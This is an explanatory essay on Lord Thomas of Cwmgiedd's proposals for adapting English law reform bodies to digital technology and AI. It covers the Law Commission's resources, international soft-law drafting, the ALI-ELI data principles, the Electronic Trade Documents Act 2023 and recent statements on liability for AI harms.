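# Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd on reforming the law for AI and digital technology

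## Lord Thomas and the bodies that reform the law

John Thomas, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd (born 1947), is a Welsh judge who led the judiciary of England and Wales as Lord Chief Justice from 2013 to 2017. He argues that the organisations that review the law and propose changes must adapt it to digital technology and artificial intelligence faster, with more money and expertise, and together with their counterparts abroad. Most of what he has said concerns digital trade, data and digital assets (things of value, such as bitcoin, that exist only as electronic records). He has said less about AI by name.

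### From the Commercial Court to the European Law Institute

Thomas began to practise in 1972 at the Commercial Bar in London, whose barristers argue disputes over shipping, insurance and finance. He became a High Court judge in 1996 and in 2002–3 was in charge of the Commercial Court, the part of the High Court that hears disputes between businesses. In *Keeping Commercial Law Up to Date*, a lecture at Aston University in March 2017, Thomas (2017) described how that court began. In 1891 Mr Justice Lawrance, a former Tory MP with a country practice, sat for 22 days on a dispute over cotton from a ship that had run aground in fog. He knew almost nothing about the relevant law and forgot about the case. After the parties had complained enough, he gave a judgment that skipped a key issue. Calls for a specialist court followed and led to the creation of the Commercial Court in 1895. Thomas concluded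 that commercial law stays current only if the people in charge of it understand commerce, and much of his later case for expertise in law reform applies the same idea to technology.

According to the Doha Forum's undated profile *Lord John Thomas*, he chairs the Financial Markets Law Committee, a London body that briefs judges on new market products and practices, and presides over the Qatar International Court in Doha. Scottish Law Reports' *Law and Commerce* lists judges on the Qatar court from Britain, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, Cyprus and Kuwait as well as Qatar. Lord Thomas also chaired the Commission on Justice in Wales, which reported in 2019.

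Thomas's most relevant role has been at the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association of judges, practitioners and academics that drafts principles and model rules for Europe. He was one of its founders in 2011 and its First Vice-President until 2023. The ALI Adviser, a site on the work of the American Law Institute (ALI), names him as one of two chairs of the institutes' joint project on data. When he recommends that states make more use of such bodies, he knows from the inside how they work, but as a founder of one he may overrate their value.

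### How the law changes

England and Wales is a common law jurisdiction. Alongside the statutes Parliament passes, it has a large body of rules that judges have made by deciding cases, and the lower courts must follow the higher ones. The current Lady Chief Justice, Carr (2026), described the method in *The Ever-Developing Common Law*, drawing on a 2015 judgment by Lord Toulson. The judge looks at how far earlier cases have gone, asks whether they can be extended by analogy to the new situation or whether an old limit is no longer justified, and considers whether the law as a whole remains coherent. The steps are usually small. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to two, to extend to accountants the confidentiality that protects a lawyer's legal advice, although Lord Neuberger accepted that the change would be logical. Three years later, in *Patel v Mirza*, the same court rewrote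 the rules on illegal transactions without waiting for legislation, after centuries of argument to which the Law Commission had contributed. Parliament can always overrule the judges if it thinks they have made a mistake.

Judges also cannot choose which questions they decide, because they depend on parties to bring cases. Many commercial parties prefer arbitration, where a private tribunal hears the dispute and usually keeps its decision confidential. Thomas quoted the retired appeal judge Sir Bernard Rix's warning that this was sending commercial law "underground". Rix wanted arbitrators to publish more of their awards, disguising the parties' identities where necessary. Thomas wanted to make it easier to appeal from arbitrators to the courts, and admitted that arbitrators had not liked the idea. The lack of public decisions is a problem for new technology, because a new kind of asset or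 contract produces no precedent until people litigate over it in open court, and by then firms may have traded for years without knowing their rights. In that lecture, Thomas gave Bitcoin, blockchain and big data as examples of areas with which the law had to keep pace, but did not include AI.

A statute can settle a whole subject before any dispute arises, but someone must research and draft it, and Parliament must find time for it. The rules of court change by a different process, in which committees of specialists draft them after wide consultation, the executive approves the drafts and Parliament scrutinises them. In his June 2017 Scarman Lecture, *'Law Reform Now' in 21st Century Britain*, Thomas (2017) suggested this process as one possible model for revising European Union law after Brexit.

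Private law governs relations between persons, including whether the buyer of a stolen bitcoin must give it back to the original owner. Public law governs the state and its regulation of others, including whether a benefits office may let an algorithm reject a claim. The Law Commission's current programme includes a scoping review of automated decision-making. Procedural law governs how courts hear cases, including how many of its emails and WhatsApp messages a company must hand to its opponent. Governing law is the legal system whose rules decide a contract or a dispute. A Singaporean software firm and its German customer can agree that English law will govern their online contract even if neither has ever done business in England, and much of London's legal business depends on foreigners making that choice.

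### Who writes the proposals

The Law Commission is the official law reform body for England and Wales. Under the *Law Commissions Act 1965* it has a chair and four other commissioners, all appointed by the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice. The chair, currently Sir Peter Fraser, must be a judge of the High Court or Court of Appeal. The Law Commission (2026) organisation chart for August lists about sixty posts in the four law reform teams, eleven of them in the commercial and common law team. The Commission also has in-house legislative drafters, so it can give ministers a bill as well as a report. The Law Commission's *About us* page lists new technologies that need a legal framework among its reasons for recommending reform. The Commission is independent and not bound by government policy, but the government does not have to follow its recommendations.

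The American Law Institute, founded in 1923, is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. Its best-known works are the Restatements, which set out American case law as ordered rules with commentary. They have no legal force of their own, but courts cite and often follow them. Thomas asked at Aston whether England should develop something similar.

ELI took ALI as its inspiration. According to the *ELI Members Day Book*, its founding committee adopted a statute and appointed the first council in Athens in April 2011. ELI is a Belgian non-profit association with a secretariat at the University of Vienna. It has 1,800 individual and 180 institutional members, including several supreme courts and law firms, according to its *Membership Brochure 2025* (2025). For each project, a small group of reporters leads the drafting, other members comment, and both the council and the membership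 must approve the result. This usually takes two years or more, which is quick for a law reform body but slow compared with how fast software changes.

The influence of the European Law Institute's (ELI's) texts depends on their quality and on the belief that their drafters are disinterested. ELI's *Articles of Association* (2025) require individual voting members to undertake to speak and vote on their own convictions, without regard to the interests of particular stakeholders. The clause doesn't cover institutions, which may choose whether to join as voting members or as observers without a vote. The European Union also provides part of ELI's funding. None of this shows that anyone has slanted a text to serve an interest, but a government that adopts ELI's rules has good reason to ask who worked on the project.

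Unlike the two institutes, UNIDROIT and UNCITRAL are backed by states. The League of Nations founded UNIDROIT in Rome in 1926. UNCITRAL, which dates from 1966 and is based in Vienna, is part of the United Nations. *The Work of UNIDROIT and the Future for the International Harmonisation of Commercial Law* (Gullifer, 2024) briefly describes how they work. A government, an international organisation or an industry association proposes a topic. At UNIDROIT, a working group of independent experts from different legal cultures then drafts a text and puts it out for public consultation. Observers from industry and elsewhere attend the drafting. UNCITRAL works in a broadly similar way.

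The next step depends on the kind of text. A treaty goes to government experts and then to a diplomatic conference, where states negotiate the wording. It binds the states that ratify it, and in Britain it takes effect in domestic law only when legislation implements it. Lawyers call this hard law. Soft law, which covers principles, model rules and guidance, binds nobody until a court or legislature adopts it or the parties write it into a contract. A company that sells data has no obligations under the data principles of ALI and ELI unless, for example, its contract includes them. A model law is a complete draft statute that states may enact with whatever changes they like. Singapore enacted UNCITRAL's 2017 model law on transferable electronic records almost word for word, while Britain adapted it more freely.

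Gullifer's examples suggest that treaties do not matter most, even though they alone are binding. UNIDROIT's 2009 convention on securities had no ratifications when she spoke in October 2024, yet many countries' laws included its principles. UNCITRAL's 1980 convention on the sale of goods is in force, but businesses often exclude it from their contracts. She expects most future work to be soft law, because it takes fewer resources to make and states find it less threatening. She has taken part in this kind of drafting, so she is not neutral either, but the ratification record does not depend on her opinion.

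The bodies that Thomas wants to cooperate already have links with one another. UNIDROIT and UNCITRAL are both institutional members of ELI, and the Law Commission attended UNIDROIT's sessions on digital assets while doing its own work on the subject. How much more cooperation would be useful remains an open question.

### Which laws should be national?

Thomas gave his most general answer to the question of which laws a nation should make for itself and which work best across borders in the 75th series of Hamlyn Lectures. He delivered the lectures in the autumn of 2023, and Cambridge University Press published them as a book in 2025. His two test cases were the law of Wales and the law of transnational commerce.

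His speaking note for the first of the Hamlyn Lectures, *Laws for a Nation* (2023), first sets aside two groups of laws. Nations should not differ over individual liberty and the other principles in human rights charters, and in commerce a nation's practical needs may favour law that operates across borders. For the many laws that remain, he proposes several factors. Law expresses a nation's values and can protect a language and a culture. A small nation can often write simpler law, because its legislators find it easier to trust the people who will administer it. A nation also needs its own judges and lawyers to develop what its legislature enacts. Limited capacity weighs against a nation making its own law, because the work takes money and skill, and some states simply copy the text of statutes from elsewhere. Where a nation belongs to a union, the purpose of the union determines which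 powers the centre needs.

He found that the Welsh settlement fell far short of these tests. The schedules that restrict the Welsh parliament's powers run to over 40 pages, compared with 17 for Scotland's. Wales has no judiciary or jurisdiction of its own, and cannot pass its own law on dangerous dogs. He thought the option most worth considering was to give Wales every power except those the United Kingdom needs as a union.

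A passage about Cardiff in the same lecture counts against reading this as a nationalist's case. Late in the nineteenth century Cardiff was one of the world's great ports, and its courts heard many commercial cases until the new Commercial Court drew them to London. Thomas thought that if Wales had kept separate courts, Cardiff would probably have developed as a place to settle shipping and coal disputes. But he was sure that its judges would have applied English commercial law, because that would have served Wales better. Whether laws should differ depends on who gains and who loses from the difference. If Wales and England treat dangerous dogs differently, few people elsewhere will notice, but every difference between the laws on two sides of a border adds to the costs of traders who deal across it.

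The line is harder to draw than the two test cases make it look. Thomas conceded that once a union has a broad economic purpose, almost anything can count as an economic matter, and he wanted a stable legal framework through which governments could share such powers. Digital technology raises this same difficulty. A diagnostic algorithm in a Welsh hospital is part of a health service for which Wales is responsible, but it is also a product that its maker wants to sell unchanged in thirty countries. The factors point in both directions, and there is no set way to weigh them.

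"Transnational" is also ambiguous. It can mean a national law that foreigners choose to use, as they choose English law, or rules that many countries draft together. The publisher's description of the book, Thomas (2025), covers both senses. It lists the success of English commercial law abroad, the growth of transnational law since the late nineteenth century, and practical options for keeping English law in use. These aims can conflict, since the more alike the world's commercial laws become, the less reason anyone has to choose England's. At Aston, Thomas described how other countries compete with English law. He said France had revised its contract code and commissioned an English translation, Germany promoted its law in a booklet, and Singapore worked to offer more certainty than English contract law did.

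Gullifer argued that competition between legal systems works only where people are free to choose among them, as they are in contract and generally are not in property. Two firms can agree on the law of their contract, but they cannot decide by agreement what a stranger must accept about who owns a token. If she is right, the case for common rules is stronger for digital assets than for contracts, where businesses often pass over a common text, as they do when they exclude the sales convention. The lectures offer less guidance on AI. The University of Birmingham's *English Commercial Law as a System for Transnational Commerce* (2023), a summary of the second lecture, lists AI with digitalisation and climate change among the changes that affect what law commerce needs. This remark about commercial law does not amount to a view on how states should regulate AI.

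The main statements and publications behind this general argument are:

- 8 March 2017: the Jill Poole Memorial Lecture at Aston University, on how judges keep commercial law up to date.
- 26 June 2017: the Scarman Lecture at Gray's Inn, on the Law Commission after Brexit and in the digital age.
- October 2019: the report of the Commission on Justice in Wales, which he chaired.
- 2021: the data principles of ALI and ELI, from the project he co-chaired.
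- 5 October 2023: the first Hamlyn Lecture, in Cardiff, on Wales.
- 1 November 2023: the second Hamlyn Lecture, in Birmingham, on English commercial law; a third, also on the law of commerce, completed the series that autumn.
- 31 October 2025: the Hamlyn Lectures as a book.

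## What he asks of national law commissions

In his Scarman Lecture of June 2017, Thomas proposed that the Law Commission should identify when national law falls behind digital technology. The lecture series honours Leslie Scarman, the Commission's first chair. Thomas took his title from *Law Reform Now*, the 1963 book in which Gerald Gardiner and Andrew Martin called for a permanent law reform body. Gardiner became Lord Chancellor in October 1964, and the following June Parliament passed the Act that created the Commission.

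Gardiner and Martin worried that centuries of piecemeal statutes and cases had left much of English law out of date. Thomas thought this repair work would never end, but he wanted the Commission to look ahead as well. He also wanted it to help with the technical side of Brexit, for example by advising which rules should decide the governing law of a contract. His digital examples included Bitcoin, blockchain, drones and Estonia's e-residency scheme, which lets foreigners run an EU business online, but he did not mention AI.

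### Why the Commission should look ahead

His first reason was commercial. Foreign businesses choose English law because it suits the way they trade, and he wanted it to keep suiting them as trade became digital. Judges could adapt some of the law case by case, but he asked whether they could do so for everything the digital economy would produce. The European Commission already thought blockchain and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) would need legislation, and Thomas said Britain had to consider whether it would need legislation too.

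He also worried about legal changes in other countries. After Brexit the EU would keep passing laws, and British exporters would still have to deal with them. Financial firms face a particular risk when they sell into a foreign market on the basis that British rules achieve the same outcome as the local ones. A change in the local rules can threaten their access, so someone in Britain has to spot it in time.

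Product liability, the law on compensation for harm from defective goods, supports Thomas's argument. The British rules date from 1987 and follow a directive that the EU has since replaced. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the Law Commission began reviewing them in September 2025, amid concern that they had not kept up with digital products, and planned to publish proposals in autumn 2026. The law firm CMS said the review "comes very late" compared with the new EU law, which seems likely to apply in Northern Ireland. If it does, someone injured by a faulty device in Belfast may find it easier to claim than someone injured in Bristol. The Commission adopted an international strategy in November 2025, but its aims are reputation, help for other legal systems, learning and collaboration. This falls short of the constant review of foreign digital law that Thomas asked for.

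His last reason was that Britain had no body to lead the work. The United States had ALI, Europe had ELI, and an Asian Business Law Institute was active in Singapore. Thomas thought the Commission could take on this role because its structure already brought judges, practitioners and academics together. Its present leadership is less mixed, since the chair is a judge and all four commissioners are professors.

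### Outside help and two kinds of friend

Large law firms, the Financial Markets Law Committee and the British Insurance Law Association were already studying how the law could keep pace with digital commerce. Thomas wanted the Commission to coordinate this work rather than do everything itself, and to have legislative proposals ready when Parliament needed them.

Thomas also proposed that the Commission bring technologists into its teams from time to time. Scarman had done the same with parliamentary drafters so that they could shape a reform from the inside. Thomas and earlier Lord Chief Justices had relied on a single outside adviser, Richard Susskind, but he thought experts within the teams would suit such a fast-moving field better.

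The Law Commission has not really brought in the non-lawyers Thomas asked for, who could warn it of what was coming. It divides its staff into lawyers, research and legal assistants, drafters, managers, support staff and one economist, with no category for technical specialists. It spent £7,500 on research and consultancy in 2025–26 and nothing the year before. A lawyer on secondment from the firm Steptoe led its work on AI, and visiting academics sometimes help without charge, but these are mostly lawyers who know about technology.

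With such help, he thought, the Commission could serve government and Parliament as both a "constructive friend" and a "critical friend". As a constructive friend it would keep producing its own proposals, as it had since 1965, but with more attention to the future. As a critical friend it would scrutinise legislation that others had proposed. This second role is more awkward, because the Commission would be criticising bills from the ministers who approve its programme, answer its reports and fund it. Thomas saw part of this danger, warning that a minister could easily obstruct the Commission by cutting its resources, and he argued that it could not be truly independent without adequate core funding.

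### Hasty law and slow law

Thomas used drones to show what happens when the law isn't ready. After a protester landed a drone carrying nuclear waste on the Japanese prime minister's office, Japan banned drones near airports and above densely populated areas, with fines of up to ¥500,000. He said laws made in haste after such incidents invariably have flaws. He thought it far better to build a framework that encouraged investment in the technology and guarded against its misuse. But he did not identify a flaw in the Japanese law, and banning drones near airports is not obviously a mistake.

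The Commission later took up drones in a project on highly automated aviation that began in late 2022. It consulted in 2024 and 2025 and reported in May 2026, about three and a half years after starting. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), it concluded that the existing framework for drones was on the whole fit for purpose, though some rules needed clarifying and others were missing. Its recommendations, listed on the project page *Aviation autonomy*, include traffic management for drones, safeguards for passengers on aircraft without a pilot, and a modernised law on hijacking. Thomas's advice to prepare early is more convincing for pilotless passenger aircraft, which are not yet in ordinary use, than for drones, but only if ministers act on the report.

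A subject reaches the Commission through one of its periodic programmes or a request from a minister. Under a 2010 protocol between the Commission and the government, the Lord Chancellor expects the responsible minister to declare a serious intention to reform an area before the Commission includes it in a programme. The Commission then researches, consults and reports, usually with a draft bill. The Law Commission Act 2009 requires the Lord Chancellor to tell Parliament every year what the government has done about the Commission's reports. A recent example is the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026). A bill that all the front benches support in principle can use a special procedure that the House of Lords approved in 2010. A Special Public Bill Committee takes evidence and does most of the work on the bill, so it needs little time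 on the floor of either House. Twelve bills have used this procedure, including one in a trial.

Britain once reformed the law much faster. In Thomas's example, the Law Revision Committee was created on 10 January 1934 and produced its first report on 17 March. The resulting Act received Royal Assent on 25 July, 196 days after the Committee was created. Thomas had no doubt that the Commission could deal as quickly with the Brexit question he had in mind.

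Reform has been slower for digital assets. The Commission published its report in June 2023, consulted on draft legislation in February 2024 and made its final recommendations for a bill that July. The government introduced the bill in September 2024, and it became law on 2 December 2025, about two and a half years after the first report. Parliament alone took almost fifteen months, more than twice as long as the entire process in 1934, although the bill was uncontroversial and used the special procedure.

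The comparison makes the 1934 committee look better than it was, however. Thomas himself said that the old committees often lacked parliamentary time and were reluctant to look at foreign law. Gardiner recalled that the Law Reform Committee, which succeeded the 1934 body, met about once a month at half past four, after its members had spent the day at work, and that someone would have to leave at six. He created the Commission because he thought that part-time committees could not reform the law systematically.

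Thomas did, however, favour more time for one stage, a committee's scrutiny of a bill. He chaired the committee on the bill that became the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, and the Christmas break gave witnesses longer than usual to write. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Trade Documents Bill [HL] Debate* (2023) records that he called this accident "highly beneficial" because the members had a firm body of written evidence before they questioned anyone. He asked Parliament to reconsider the procedure, which normally gave a committee 28 days. In the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the Commission's chair, Sir Peter Fraser, credited him with the idea of extending the limit, which is now 42 days. Two more weeks make little difference to a process that lasts years, and they give experts a better chance of catching mistakes.

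Much of the delay arises outside Parliament. Fraser told the committee that the Commission took about two years on average to produce a report, and that he would like to reduce this to eighteen months. A project may have only one lawyer and one research assistant. Ministers can then take longer to respond than the Commission took to write the report. The Commission reported on wedding law in July 2022, and the government responded in October 2025. Fraser thought the general election explained only part of that gap.

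Thomas quoted Lord Faulks, then a justice minister, reminding the House of Lords in 2014 that governments need not act on the Law Commission's proposals. By March 2026, according to the Commission, governments had implemented, or were still implementing, all or part of 171 of its 262 reports (65%) and had rejected 31. The Commission still lists its 2021 advice on smart contracts, one of the subjects Thomas had singled out, as pending.

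The 2010 protocol makes the Law Commission's proposals more likely to be implemented by screening out subjects that no minister wants to reform. But it poorly suits the role Thomas had in mind. He wanted the Commission to work on problems before they became urgent, yet it can add a subject to its programme only after persuading a minister that the law needs to change.

### Money and politics

Thomas expected the objection that the state could not afford a wider role, and said that anyone who raised it did not understand the world Britain faced. He did not estimate the cost. The Commission's finances since then support his worry about core funding, though they are not desperate. It received £5.16 million in core funding for 2025–26, while its running costs, excluding offices, were £6.69 million. It covers the difference by charging other departments for the projects they request. That year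 the fees exceeded the shortfall, and the Commission returned £577,000, nearly four times a commissioner's salary, to the Ministry of Justice.

The Commission can't count on this income. A change to its funding in 2020 was supposed to end its dependence on fees, but Fraser told the Justice Committee that rising costs had made it dependent on them again. He described the system as "creaking round the edges". He did not think it had damaged the Commission's independence, but he saw a risk that people would think it had. Fees can also influence what the Commission works on. A department that wants a review of farming rules can pay for one, but no department has an obvious reason to pay for general monitoring of digital technology. A project on how public bodies review their own decisions, which would have taken account of growing automation, is on hold until the Commission has the resources.

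In *The Future of Law Reform*, a lecture he gave in early 2025, Fraser (2024) called the Commission's budget tiny and asked for a fifth commissioner. There have been four commissioners since 1965, while the High Court has grown from about 60 judges to 108. He expected AI to take up more of the Commission's time. He also argued that the Commission repays its cost many times over, and said the Electronic Trade Documents Act alone would bring benefits in the billions within a few years. The annual report's estimate is lower, at about £670 million over ten years from the five most valuable projects completed since 2019. It is hard to see how both figures can be right, since the trade documents report dates from 2022 and so falls within that period, but even the lower figure is large compared with the Commission's cost.

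The previous Parliament's Justice Committee had also suggested adding another commissioner, who might cover digital technology and AI. Fraser raised the idea of a fifth commissioner with two Lord Chancellors and said it met with little enthusiasm.

Law reform would still be political even with more money. Thomas quoted Stephen Cretney, a former commissioner, who said that every reform, however technical, contains the seeds of political controversy. Thomas responded that the Commission must remain neutral and independent. That protects its reputation, but it does not get a contested bill through Parliament, because the special procedure is open only to bills that all the front benches support. The parties did not dispute whether a bitcoin can be property, but they might well disagree about who should pay when an AI system misreads a medical scan, since the developer, the hospital and the patient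 all want different answers.

The Commission can still succeed with harder subjects. It and the Scottish Law Commission reported on self-driving vehicles in 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 without using the special procedure. But a bill of that kind has to compete with the government's other bills for parliamentary time.

### Judges or Parliament?

In July 2025 the Law Commission began the kind of forward-looking work Thomas had asked for by publishing a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. The paper explains why AI is difficult for existing law. An AI system can pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, and even its developers may be unable to explain what it produced. Yet a person is usually liable only if their act caused the harm, and sometimes only if they intended it. Several firms may also be involved, with one training the model, another adapting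 it and a third putting it to use. The system itself has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. Uncertainty about who is liable makes insurance harder to obtain, and without insurance a victim may get no compensation.

The Commission raised the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, which it called potentially radical and perhaps premature. It made no proposals for reform because it wanted to start a discussion and find out which areas most needed work. In November, Fraser told the Justice Committee that there was probably a "massive project" to be done on AI and the law. He compared AI to the railways, which had forced the law to deal with tickets, conditions of carriage and liability for crashes. He said the Commission could find the staff for such a project but did not have them ready.

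The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has now answered one of the paper's main questions. The Taskforce is an industry-led group, supported by the Ministry of Justice, that sets out how English law applies to new technology. It published its statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the Taskforce as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce concluded that contract, negligence, product liability and other established parts of the law can largely deal with harm from AI, without a special liability regime. The statement amounts to a case for letting judges adapt the common law themselves.

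Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports some of the specific findings. Professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, or for not using it if a competent colleague in the same field would have. A business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

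The Taskforce was not much quicker than the Commission. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* dates the Taskforce's AI subcommittee to December 2024, so the statement took about nineteen months. But the statement needed no bill. It is not legally binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, though courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The Taskforce also did some of the coordinating that Thomas had wanted the Commission to do. According to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*, the drafters consulted a group of experts that included Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's AI paper, and Sarah Green, who had led the Commission's work on trade documents.

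If the Taskforce is right, the case for legislation is weaker for AI liability than Thomas thought it was for digital commerce in general. Judges don't need parliamentary time, and a judge who decides one dispute on its facts is less likely to build a rule around a technology that soon disappears. Thomas accepted in 2017 that judges might handle some of the changes, and in 2026 he said that they move faster than legislatures. But the statement is the Taskforce's view of what courts would decide, and the Taskforce has some reason to find English law adequate because its job includes promoting the use of that law. Courts can confirm the view only in cases that reach judgment, and a person with a small claim against a large company may never obtain one.

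Thomas gave another reason not to leave too much to the courts, though he was discussing EU law after Brexit, not AI. Judges must answer the questions litigants bring them even where Parliament has left a gap, and if the answer involves a political choice, people accuse them of making political decisions. Deciding who should bear the cost of AI's mistakes is arguably a political choice too.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights was much less satisfied with the present law than the Taskforce. It called the law "patchy and confused" and warned that some victims would be unable to get redress. It also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. The committee was considering regulation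 and human rights as well as private law, so it did not contradict the Taskforce outright. Courts may be able to apply the existing rules to AI even if those rules put the loss on the wrong party. Judges usually develop the law in small steps from earlier cases, so they are badly placed to make a wholesale change to who bears the loss, but Parliament could do so by statute. The Commission's review of product liability will cover AI among other products, so it may deal with part of the question.

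## Rules drafted across borders and how they become national law

Thomas has worked on drafting cross-border rules and on turning such rules into statute, though none of the three texts described here is a law about AI. He helped to produce the data principles of the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute. His Lords committee examined the bill for the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, which adapts a UN model law. He also spoke on the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, whose drafters studied foreign rules but copied none.

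### The data principles

Thomas co-chaired the data project with the American lawyer Steven Weise. The reporters were Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, for ELI, and Neil Cohen of Brooklyn Law School, for ALI. ALI's members approved the text in May 2021, and ELI followed later that year.

*ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy*, a guide by Weise, Thomas and colleagues (2023), explains why they thought data needed rules of its own. Anyone can copy data at almost no cost, and many people can use it at once, so the law on selling goods fits it badly. If a contract doesn't specify what the buyer may do with the data, a court has little guidance, so the principles supply defaults. A buyer who receives full control of the data may use it for any lawful purpose, while one who can only view it on the seller's system must keep to the agreed purposes.

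The drafters avoided some of the most contentious questions, probably because the text had to work in both America and Europe. They left privacy law and intellectual property alone, and did not decide whether rights in data amount to ownership. People in both places disagreed about whether those who help to generate data should share in the profits. The principles allow them a share only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone's contribution was unique.

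In one of the guide's examples, a farming company buys a "smart" tractor that analyses the soil as it works. The manufacturer puts the readings into a database that people looking to buy farmland can use to judge what the land is worth. The farming company wants the manufacturer to stop doing this.

The first step under Principle 18 is to decide who had a share in generating the data. Four factors count, in descending order of weight: whose property the data describes, whose activity or equipment produced it, who assembled it into something new, and who developed the product that generated it. The first two favour the farm, which owns the land and operates the tractor, while the others favour the manufacturer. Both have a share, but the farm's is probably larger.

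That share alone doesn't entitle the farm to anything. Under Principle 21, the farm must show that the database is likely to cause it significant harm, that it helped to generate the data for a different and inconsistent purpose, and that it could not reasonably have been expected to help if it had foreseen the harm. It has a good case, because it bought the tractor to grow crops and a database that reveals poor soil could lower the price of its land. A court would still have to weigh the manufacturer's interests, the two sides' bargaining power and the public interest, which includes some interest in buyers knowing what they are paying for. The test is sensible, but neither side could predict the result with much confidence.

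The EU's Data Act, adopted in late 2023, is firmer. It gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. It also forbids the company holding the data from using it to learn about a user's assets in ways that could undermine the user's market position. The farmer would surely prefer that rule to a list of factors.

Weise and colleagues responded to the EU's consultation and met officials, and they trace the Act's approach to co-generated data to their own work. They also report that Germany's Data Ethics Commission adopted the approach in full in 2019 and that the principles influenced UNCITRAL. They are judging their own influence, and Wendehorst co-chaired the German commission, so its endorsement was not independent. Still, the commission's report came out two years before either institute had approved the final text, so soft law can influence legislators while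 it is still a draft. That helps with Thomas's worry about speed, but it also means that the members' vote, which is supposed to guarantee quality, can come too late to affect what legislators adopt.

ELI has since written model rules on automated contracting, for digital assistants that buy things on a consumer's behalf. These rules are more directly relevant to AI than the data principles are.

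### A bill of lading without paper

A carrier issues a bill of lading when it takes cargo on board. The bill is a receipt and evidence of the contract of carriage. It is also a document of title, so whoever holds the original can claim the goods. Suppose a British exporter ships grain to Singapore. The exporter gives the bill to a bank as security for a loan, the bank releases it to the buyer in return for payment, and the buyer hands it over at the port to collect the grain. Lord Holmes, a member of Thomas's committee, said the bill could take seven to ten days to change hands. During the pandemic, he recalled, ships queued outside Singapore because the documents they needed were on grounded planes at Heathrow.

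An exporter who emails a bill of lading as a PDF keeps a copy and could send it to a second buyer. English law also held that a person could possess only tangible objects. In *OBG v Allan* in 2007, the House of Lords refused to extend conversion, the usual claim against someone who wrongly takes or keeps goods, to intangible property. In *Your Response v Datateam* in 2014, the Court of Appeal ruled that a company could not hold on to a publisher's database until the publisher paid its bill, because nobody can possess a database. An electronic bill of lading therefore could not do the main job of a paper one. Some platforms got round this by making every user sign the same contract, but the contract did not bind outsiders.

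The 2017 UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records (MLETR) relies on functional equivalence, which means identifying what a paper document does and accepting any electronic method that does the same. The electronic record must contain the information required in the paper document. A reliable method must identify it as the authoritative record, keep it intact and put it under the exclusive control of an identified person. Exclusive control then satisfies any legal requirement of possession, and a transfer of control counts as delivery. The model law doesn't require blockchain or any other particular technology.

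Singapore adopted exclusive control as the equivalent of possession. The British Act sets similar technical conditions, but section 3 provides that a person can possess an electronic document that meets them. A reliable system must distinguish the document from its copies, protect it from unauthorised changes and prevent more than one person from controlling it at a time. It must also let the person in control prove that they control the document, and end their control when it passes to someone else. When the exporter transfers the grain bill to the bank, the bank gets possession of it, just as if a courier had delivered the paper. If someone later insists on paper, the holder can convert the bill, and the electronic version ceases to have effect.

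Thomas told the committee in February 2023 that for all practical purposes the British and Singaporean routes led to the same result, because both met the standard of the model law. As Parallel Parliament records, he saw two advantages in possession. Judges could build directly on the case law on paper bills, which English courts had developed over centuries and traders used worldwide. Possession also requires an intention to possess, which might help a court do justice in a rare case where something had gone badly wrong. In the debate, Lord Lansley gave the example of a document forced into the control of someone who didn't want it. The judge in charge of the Commercial Court and several leading academics, including Gullifer, also favoured possession.

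Thomas is probably right about ordinary transfers. But if intention to possess ever changes the result of an English case, a court in Singapore might decide the same case differently, so this advantage counts slightly against his claim that the routes are equivalent. The Act also has no equivalent of the model law's article on foreign records, which stops a court from rejecting an electronic record solely because it was issued or used abroad. English courts have to rely on their general rules about governing law.

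Lord Thomas complained that the bill did not mention the model law, MLETR. He said the bill would have been pointless unless it was fully consistent with MLETR, because traders would not give up paper without a common legal regime. At his request, the minister confirmed that this consistency was the bill's purpose. English judges may consult a clear ministerial statement when a statute is ambiguous, so the omission may matter little in English courts. It matters more to a foreign bank's lawyer, who will find an Act about possession with no sign that it belongs to an international scheme. Thomas asked the Law Commission and parliamentary drafters to state the link in future bills of this kind.

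### Why most bills are still on paper

Thomas warned the committee that getting people to use the new law would be much harder than changing it. The Act came into force in September 2023, and the figures since then support his warning. *Rapid Evidence Review on the SME Capability and Digitalising Trade with ETDs* (Garnizova, Strong and Fisch, 2026), a review for the Department for Business and Trade, put electronic bills at under 4% of all bills of lading. Its sources date from 2017 to 2025, so the share may now be higher. A presentation by DCSA (2025), an association of container shipping lines, gave a figure of 12.8% in November 2025, though it may not count the same bills.

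The International Chamber of Commerce's *Survey shows steady rise of global adoption of electronic Bills of Lading* (2024) reports a much higher figure, with 49.2% of respondents using electronic bills. Most of those respondents also used paper, so the figure is little guide to the share of bills issued electronically. Nine major carriers have promised to issue half their bills electronically by 2028 and all of them by 2030. Usage would have to almost quadruple from 12.8% to reach the first target. According to Garnizova and colleagues, it has doubled since 2023.

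The reasons for the slow uptake are mostly practical. *SME Capability and Digitalising Trade with Electronic Trade Documents*, by McHugh and Savatherajan, draws on interviews that the polling company Ipsos held with 15 small exporters and eight trade intermediaries in February and March 2026. Few of the exporters knew about the Act, and many left their paperwork to freight forwarders. If one customs authority, bank or carrier insists on an original, the whole shipment tends to stay on paper. Britain still has some paper requirements too. A sample of 23 is too small to show how common each problem is, but the problems explain why a change in one country's law has so little effect.

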